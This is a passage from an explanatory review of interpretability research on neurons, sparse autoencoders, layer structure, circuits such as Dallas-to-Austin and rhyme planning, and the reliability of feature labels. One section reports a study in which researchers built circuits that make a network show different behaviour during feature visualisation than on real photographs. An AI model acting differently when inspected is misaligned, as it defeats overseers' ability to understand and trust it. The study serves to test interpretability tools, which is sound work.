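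testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate what they will do in situations nobody has tested, so it matters which texts the evidence comes from. A description that works on ordinary text may be least reliable for the unusual prompts where people need it most. The paper itself is more careful than some of the discussion around it, and says outright that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

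### What a neuron writes

The neurons in the cat-and-car debate were all named for the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' outputs instead. In a transformer, each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation only sets how much of that vector is added to the residual stream. Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

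One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it adds "John" to the residual stream. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron is as strange as the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description based on those inputs didn't mention John.

The researchers used a tool called the J-lens to read an output vector. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as a tool that turns a model's activations into something a person can interpret, usually a ranking of tokens. The simplest kind compares a vector directly with the directions the model uses to score the next token. This can be misleading for a vector from an early layer, because later layers may transform it before it affects the output.

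Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J stands for Jacobian, a table that lists how much each number in a later vector would change after a tiny change to each number in the current one. The tables differ from one context to another, so the method averages them over a large number of tokens. With $\bar{J}_\ell$ for the average table at layer $\ell$ and $U$ for the directions of the tokens, a neuron's output vector $w$ gets the scores

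$U \bar{J}_\ell\, w$

Suppose a neuron outputs the vector (1, 0), and later layers on average turn that into (0, 1). The lens then lists the tokens whose directions are close to (0, 1), because that is what the neuron contributes to the final result.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some tokens contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Even a perfect lens of this kind outputs only tokens, but a neuron may have a precise function that no word describes, such as contributing the cosine of an angle in modular addition.

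With this tool, Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated things, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This tests superposition more directly than counting the odd inputs a neuron responds to. If neuron A in the earlier table wrote to a residual stream, it would add information about both cats and cars every time, and other neurons would have to cancel whichever was irrelevant. Such double contributions seem to be rare, at least for concepts the lens can read.

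The second objection is that the same concept may look different in each layer, so each layer would need its own dictionary. When researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. We would expect something like this because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, which the study partly supports. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent things related to the fact. Hinton's family-tree network represented people in much the same way. Single neurons can therefore represent parts of a fact even when no single neuron represents the whole fact.

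### Copying a sparse layer into a smaller one

The argument would be easier to settle if the right units were known in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model with this in mind and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for every token and sets the others to zero, so each neuron has to specialise.

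The test of whether the neurons are readable used a language model to describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activate it most. The model then used each description to sort 20 new examples into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Random guessing would sort half of them correctly on average.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, 8,192 neurons per layer | 66.7% |
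| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, 256 neurons per layer | 56.5% |

The ordinary model with 32 times as many neurons as the smallest did somewhat better, but most of the improvement came from limiting how many neurons are active. This is some evidence against Cammarata's view that neurons specialise when they have enough room. But the models are tiny, and GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions in a single attempt, so the test may have missed explanations that a more thorough search would find.

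The researchers then trained a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture. So superposition can occur in a language model's MLP layer when the layer is trained to reproduce more features than it has neurons.

That seems to contradict the experiment in which Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10, but the two networks had different tasks. His network could learn again from scratch and form broader categories. The small layer in the sparse-transformer study had to match the output of existing features, so replacing ten kinds of curve with one wouldn't have been good enough. It is debatable which of the two is closer to ordinary training. Predicting text rewards fine distinctions, because the right next word often depends on a particular name or phrase, but the model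 isn't given existing features to match. The 150 neurons in a mixture could also have related functions, in which case some of what looks like superposition would be a broader category.

An SAE trained on a layer's output can largely miss the layer's neurons, even when those neurons are clean. Korznikov and colleagues could test this in the same study because the true neurons were known. They matched each neuron's output vector with the closest direction in the SAE. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions would get roughly 0.24. A transcoder, a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, did better, at 0.709.

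### One broad job or several packed together

Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, said the essay is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

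Potts's first objection was fair when the essay appeared, and the papers of November 2026 only partly answer it. They make it hard to maintain that studying neurons is hopeless, but they don't show that superposition is absent, because a neuron with one broad job and a neuron with several jobs packed together can look alike. Someone who is free to choose the description after seeing the examples can often redescribe a mixture, such as "cats and the fronts of cars", as a single broad job, such as "V shapes".

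Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by writing the description down first and then testing it on inputs for which the explanations predict different responses. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a fireboat's water jets but not to a cat photographed so that its head makes no V. If it stores cats and cars in superposition, it should respond to the cat but not to the jets.

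Another test is how later neurons use the neuron. If it has one broad job, they should use it in much the same way whatever activated it. If it represents several features in superposition, some of them should combine it with other neurons to cancel the unwanted meanings, as the car reader does by subtracting B from A. Cammarata looked for such a combination in the car circuit and didn't find one. A systematic search through a language model's weights would give much stronger evidence either way.

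Training the same network from different random starting weights would also help. In the simplest version of superposition, many ways of packing unrelated features are about equally good, so cats might share a neuron with cars in one network and with pianos in the next. If the grouping comes from a real similarity such as shape, it should recur across networks. The test isn't perfect, because superposition could also favour the same pairs each time if those features never occur together, which makes them safer to pack.

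Finally, researchers need to check the judgement that two things are related. They could show raters real mixtures alongside mixtures of randomly chosen neurons, without saying which are real, to measure how often raters find a common theme where there is none. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, which could include this control.

Even a neuron that passes all of these tests may not be enough by itself. In the network that adds numbers on a circle, a neuron that tracks the cosine of an angle has a single function, but the cosine doesn't determine a position on the circle without the sine. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is still an open question.

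## Whether layers build simple features into complex ones

The best evidence that layers build simple features into complex ones is still the car and dog-head circuits in InceptionV1. They show that an image network can do this, but not that a network has to do it to perform well, or that language models do it too.

### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built image classifiers that cannot assemble whole objects, to see how well they would do. They called them BagNets, and the small-patch network in the texture experiments was one of them. A BagNet works in three steps:

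1. A stack of convolutional layers turns each small patch of the photograph into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier turns those numbers into a score for each of the thousand ImageNet categories.
3. The network averages each category's scores over all the patches, and the category with the highest average wins.

The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the network can't use their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of five loose wheels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wheel scores 4 for "bicycle", a frame or a saddle scores 2, and background scores 0. A bicycle with two wheels, a frame, a saddle and one patch of background averages 2.4. The five wheels average 4, so a BagNet would give the wheels a higher bicycle score than the actual bicycle.

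The photographs are 224 pixels wide. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet has the right category among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it does so 87.6% of the time. Small details are therefore often enough to identify the category in this collection of photographs. For example, BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

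Some ordinary networks behave similarly. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the local textures but not the overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. They also hid several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In VGG-16, the effects of hiding parts more than about 30 pixels apart mostly added up, as they would in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, and the scrambling method doesn't work on them at all.

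So a network can do well on ImageNet without the last step of the textbook hierarchy, in which parts in the right arrangement make up an object. The earlier steps may still occur, since a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak, and a BagNet has dozens of layers that could build a beak detector out of edges and curves. The result also does not refute the dog-head circuit, which depends on the head being on the correct side of the neck. But it does make accuracy alone poor evidence that a network contains such circuits.

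### Layers that work side by side

The residual stream of a transformer changes what it means for one layer to come after another, because every layer adds to it. Let $h_0$ be the vector entering two layers, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be what each layer computes from its input. The vector after both layers is

$h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$

Two layers work in sequence, and their order matters, if the second depends on what the first added to the original vector, $h_0$. If the second responds only to $h_0$, the layers work in parallel and swapping them would make little difference.

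Attention is a further complication, because it lets a layer use what earlier layers computed at other tokens. A feature that layer 5 computes for one word may have no effect until layer 20 processes another word much later in the sentence. The steps of a computation can therefore be spread along the text as well as through the layers, which has no close equivalent in an image network.

### Deleting and swapping layers

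Removing a layer from a network tests how much the other layers depend on it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Veit and colleagues removed layers from image networks. Networks whose layers add to a running sum still performed well, but networks without this design did not. The 2023 paper repeated the test on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial.

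Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also swapped neighbouring layers so that, for example, layer 12 ran before layer 11. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 12 and 48 layers on a million tokens of text. Deleting or swapping layers in the middle of the network typically left a model with 72–95% of its original prediction accuracy, without retraining. Models with more layers were less affected, and swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

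This result is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy. If layer 12 detected combinations of features that layer 11 had just built, it should fail when it runs before layer 11. The result makes more sense if neighbouring layers mostly work in parallel, and it fits the finding that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of a model.

However, each test changed only one or two layers, so everything the other layers had added stayed in the residual stream, and later layers can sometimes compensate for a loss. The tests also averaged over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. When Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, its score on a broad test of knowledge changed little, but it did worse at mathematics, where one would most expect a model to need several steps in order.

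### Four proposed stages

Although neighbouring layers are often interchangeable, the beginning, middle and end of a model do different things. Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages:

1. The first layers join word pieces. Attention goes mainly to the last few tokens, and some attention heads specialise in collecting the pieces of a long word at its final token.
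2. The next layers build features. Probes for properties such as place and time improve quickly here, but the model makes little progress towards choosing the next token.
3. From about halfway, the model turns these features into predictions. Many neurons whose output raises the scores of particular tokens appear at this point, and they become most common about 85% of the way through.
4. The last few layers sharpen the prediction. Here the most common specialised neurons are ones that lower the scores of particular tokens.

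In the third stage, many neurons seem to contribute to the same prediction. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than any probe that used one, as one would expect if the prediction depended on the neurons' combined output. The researchers describe the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and more than one stage can occur at once.

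The first two stages look much like the textbook hierarchy, with word pieces in place of edges. The last two go from general features back to particular tokens. A neuron near the end that raises the score for "ing" isn't detecting anything more abstract than a neuron in the middle that responds to a topic.

### What the second half of a model does

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) skipped individual layers in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems and measured how this changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the first half changed their contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on later tokens, though it did affect the current prediction. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the prediction of the next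 token rather than produce intermediate results for other layers to use. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found much the same in models trained on protein sequences, so the pattern isn't limited to human language.

Csordás and colleagues then checked whether harder problems make a model rely on later layers. If $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by skipping it, the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

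$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. With three layers of importance 3, 2 and 1, it is (3 + 4 + 3)/6, or about 1.7. If the importances are 1, 2 and 3 instead, it rises to about 2.3. In real models, the score didn't increase with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or with the number of facts that a question linked together. There were only 20 examples at each level, but the result is surprising if models solve longer problems by building up more intermediate results from layer to layer.

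Extra layers don't seem to add higher-level features on top of the existing ones either. The researchers trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. If the larger model had used its extra layers for higher-level features, its first layers should have matched the smaller model's layers one for one, and its last layers should have had no good match.

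In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest that most middle layers make similar small corrections to the prediction, each with its own errors, and that adding layers helps because the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equal in size, doubling the number of layers halves the expected squared error of their average. In a fit to about 200 language models, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell at roughly this rate.

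They also measured how far each layer of a Pythia model turns the residual-stream vector. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. This was true of 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions they checked were the first token of a document. In a hierarchy of detectors, one would expect the vector to stop changing early for simple inputs and to keep changing for complicated ones.

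But the angle shows only how much a layer adds. A layer could write one decisive new fact into the stream and barely turn the vector. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so a few tokens that need several steps of reasoning would hardly affect it. The study is good evidence about what most layers do most of the time, but it doesn't rule out chains of computation across layers.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

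*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or directly, through a learned association between Dallas and Austin in sentences like this.

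To tell these apart, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons, then traced which features raised the activations of which others for this one prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both groups then activated features for saying "Austin". There was also a shortcut alongside this route, so the model did some of both.

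This diagram describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The substitution test is the most convincing evidence. The researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, leaving "Dallas" in the text. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for the same task uses plain neurons, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder.

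This is multi-step computation, because later features use an intermediate result that was not in the prompt, and in that respect it supports the layering claim. But the steps are more like looking up one fact and using it to look up another than like combining simple features into complex ones. Texas isn't made of Dallas in the way that a car is made of wheels and windows, and Austin is no more abstract than Dallas.

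The circuit is also consistent with the finding that harder questions don't use deeper layers. A model could fit a two-step lookup into its layers but be unable to add steps when a question needs more. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has shown how much of a model's computation consists of chains like this.

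A model gets around the limit on depth by writing out its reasoning. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text that the first layer takes as input, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The order of events was different when Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

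Those features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different structure and ending. They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features.

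In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations at the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the model would normally have continued with "enduring every trick". After the change, "enduring sun and rain" became the more likely continuation.

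To check whether the earlier words were leading up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model they tested chose the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. Even models with a billion parameters showed some planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme becomes more concentrated at the line break in larger models, although its probes can't show that the models use this information.

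In one model, Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also traced how the plan affects later words. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the end of the first line while the model generates the second. Copying only these two heads' activations from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The MLP layers that follow turn the information into particular words.

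Part of this fits the layering claim well. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for whole words with that sound, and those lead to a choice of phrase. But the "rabbit" feature is active before the model writes the line that ends in "rabbit", so it can't be a summary of that line. The model selects a likely ending first and then words that lead to it, whereas in the textbook picture the parts come first and determine the whole.

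### Later layers and abstract features

In language models, the most abstract features are usually in the middle layers. They would be in the last layers if each layer built more abstract features than the one before. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and measured how many features were active both for a paragraph and for its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end depended heavily on the language.

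The model also uses these shared features. When asked for the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages, it used middle-layer features for opposites. When the researchers replaced these with synonym features found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time.

Other methods point to the same region:

- *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rules which don't depend on particular words show up most clearly in the middle layers, while the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on features of the input.
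- *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the best place to read the quality of an answer was between 56% and 70% of the way through each of five models.
- *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that middle layers also match recordings of human brain activity better than the final layers do.

This is because a language model outputs a particular token in a particular language, so its last layers have to turn whatever the earlier layers have computed back into something specific. An image classifier outputs a category such as "dog", which is more general than the pixels. Its task therefore pushes the layers from specific to general all the way to the end, which may be why the textbook picture suits it better.

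*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows the reverse order. A model saw an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete the same pattern with two new tokens. The answer was the token in the A role under ABA and the token in the B role under ABB. The researchers trained a probe on ABA to tell whether a certain token was the answer, then tested it on ABB. A probe that had learned to detect "this token is A" would give opposite results on ABB from one that had learned to detect "this token is the answer".

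In layers 0 to 4, the probe always followed the abstract role. From layer 7 onwards, it always followed the concrete answer, with the change-over in layers 5 and 6. This order is what one would expect if the role is a step towards the answer, though the only evidence is from probing a model trained on artificial sequences.

The two meanings of "later" are easiest to tell apart in models that reuse their layers. These looped models run the same block of layers several times, so each layer works both early and late in the computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models with ordinary ones. In Ouro and Parcae, each loop went through roughly the same stages as a full pass through a comparable ordinary model. A version of Llama converted to use loops repeated only the middle stages, and Huginn didn't match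 any known ordinary model.

Extra loops can still be useful. In Huginn, probes for the right answer to science questions improved for about the first ten loops and then levelled off. In three of the four models, each layer's output eventually settled to nearly the same vector on every loop. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 settles in a similar way. Starting from 0, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, with each step changing the result less.

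Ouro never settles in this way, and it has no separate final layers to produce the next token. By the end of a loop its activations are close to a prediction, so the early layers of the next loop convert them back into a more general form. These layers do the work of an earlier stage even though they run after the previous loop's final layers.

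## Whether the labels researchers give to features are accurate

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin works only if the features labelled "Texas" stand for Texas. Nearly every finding about what a network represents includes a step in which a person or a language model looks at some examples and writes a label. People are good at finding themes, so some of the order in these accounts may come from the labelling rather than the network.

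### How researchers make and test a label

To label a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent in a language model, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that most activate that neuron or latent. A person, or more often another language model, then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Researchers test whether the description is accurate on passages that its writer didn't see. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three tests in the table.

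| Test | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A model uses the description to sort passages into active and silent ones | Rare exceptions, and silent passages that closely resemble active ones |
| Fuzzing | A model sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the active tokens | The same |
| Simulation | A model predicts the activation on every token, and researchers correlate this with the real activations | Weak activations, which barely affect the correlation |
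| Generation | A model writes new text that fits the description, and researchers check whether it causes activation | Anything else that causes activation |
| Ablation and steering | Researchers switch the neuron or latent off, or turn it up, and check whether the output changes as the label suggests | Backup mechanisms that hide an effect, and effects that occur only at unnatural strengths |

Only the last test checks how the network uses the neuron or latent. The others compare the label with the inputs, so a label can pass all of them and still leave out what the neuron or latent mainly does, as with the neuron that adds "John" to the residual stream after quite different questions.

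The choice of passages also affects a label's score, because a label based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, as with CLIP's neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored labels by simulation, both on a mix of top and random passages and on random passages alone. Scores were much lower on random passages alone, although SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

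### Why a score of 95% can mislead

Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of examples that activate a neuron or latent and examples that don't. In real text, most neurons and latents are inactive nearly all the time, so a label's score on a balanced test doesn't directly measure how well it predicts activity there.

Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 10,000. Someone using its label correctly classifies 95% of the active tokens and 95% of the silent ones, so the label scores 95% in a balanced test. Now take a million tokens of ordinary text:

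- The latent is active on 100 of them, and the person flags 95 of these.
- It is silent on the other 999,900, and the person wrongly flags 5% of these, or 49,995.

Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged tokens are right, or about 0.2%. In general, if the latent is active on a share $r$ of tokens, and the label is right on a share $s$ of active tokens and $t$ of silent ones, the share of flagged tokens that are right is

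$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)(1-t)}$

To be right about even half of the tokens it flags, the label in this example would have to be right on about 99.99% of the tokens where the feature is inactive. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because the label "never active" would be right 99.99% of the time.

How bad the problem is depends on whether the test counts tokens or passages. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues built, whose labels scored 86.6% in a balanced test, an average neuron is active on about 1 token in 1,000. If passages were 100 tokens long and activations were spread evenly, such a neuron would be active somewhere in about 9% of ordinary passages. If the error rate were the same for passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, about 40% of the flagged passages would be correctly flagged, which is far above 0.2% but far below 86.6%.

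Balanced scores are still a fair way to compare two labels for the same latent, but they don't measure how well a label predicts when the latent will be active.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a convincing label can depend on which texts a researcher uses. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For each of several neurons, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

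In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described somebody taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set would have supported a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

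Pairs of annotators checked whether the patterns were real by looking at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons and in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common. But the annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, so the neurons had no advantage over random directions.

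This seems to happen because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may all be on one new estate, but that doesn't make "north" mean "new estate", and in the next town the northernmost houses may be farms.

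Some directions had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a word steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within any one text collection and 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four.

This study is weaker evidence against single neurons than it may appear, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that leaves BERT's last layer, not neurons inside an MLP. There is little reason to expect those coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* likewise found that coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions. The warning about top examples still applies to any neuron or direction, but researchers can easily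 address it by checking whether the same label fits the top examples from several collections of text.

### Pictures that show the wrong thing

Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection of examples, but the images it produces can be unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs, as *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows.

They did this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose neuron $F$ responds to feathers and neuron $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation. The two are easy to distinguish, and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. With a very large number $k$, the rest of the circuit comes down to

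$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. The new neuron $A$ therefore responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, which makes the program draw a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated this circuit to give every neuron in the last layer a different neuron's picture. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 pictures for one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. This second method needs no classifier, because optimised images produce much larger activations than photographs. Extra neurons with very negative biases therefore stay inactive on photographs but determine the picture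 during visualisation.

Nobody hid such circuits in the networks that researchers usually study, so this doesn't show that the curve detectors or dog-head neurons are mislabelled. Geirhos and colleagues' finding about ordinary networks is more relevant. An optimised image that represents cats well should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do, but they found that optimised images mostly activate different ones. Cammarata's revised method, which produced the "V shape" label for the cat-and-car neuron, is meant to fix this.

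### Good labels for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds many interpretable features in one, finding such features in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced them.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from one with random weights.

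In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore works only if each word has a consistent vector, which a random network can provide. The word "dog" enters the network with the same vector each time, and the random layers don't destroy that information. An SAE can then find a latent for "dog", and the label "the word 'dog'" will be right.

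So the labels for random networks may be accurate, but their accuracy wouldn't show that the networks had learned any computation. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, they still mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

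In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) but kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B. In the version that did best, each latent's direction started at random and could move only slightly during training. The labels for that version's latents scored 0.88 in a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The test used 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was silent.

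That control is less random than it sounds, because training could still change each direction substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could turn it by up to 37 degrees. At that limit, the direction is 0.8 times the starting vector plus 0.6 times a vector that training found. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large learned component. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Learning clearly matters to the labels, but the scores hardly distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly random one.

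The partly random SAE also did about as well as the ordinary one on a causal test. The researchers edited latents to change one fact about a city, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as which language people speak there. The ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 and the partly random one 0.73. When the directions couldn't change at all during training, the score was still around 0.6. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence for a set of labelled latents than it seems, unless the researchers also report how well random directions do.

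Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. All four SAE designs missed most of the features, even though they reconstructed the activations accurately, accounting for about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

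### Different runs find different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed, which shouldn't matter much if SAEs uncover a fixed list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents in each SAE, only 30% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. For a smaller model and smaller SAEs, the figure was 42%. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

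Latents that recurred in the other SAE had better labels on average, but latents with good labels did not always recur. For example, one latent's label, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The overlap may be higher partly because these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger SAEs.

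Removing the stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable latents often mentioned word fragments (38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents), while labels for stable latents more often described phrases or broader meanings. GPT-5 predicted from the label alone, with 88% accuracy, whether a latent was stable.

The unstable latents didn't recur individually, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Two people can correctly describe positions on a flat field using different pairs of axes, one north and east, the other north-east and south-east, even though the field has no axes of its own. Likewise, a label for an unstable latent can accurately describe what activates it without naming a unit that the model uses.

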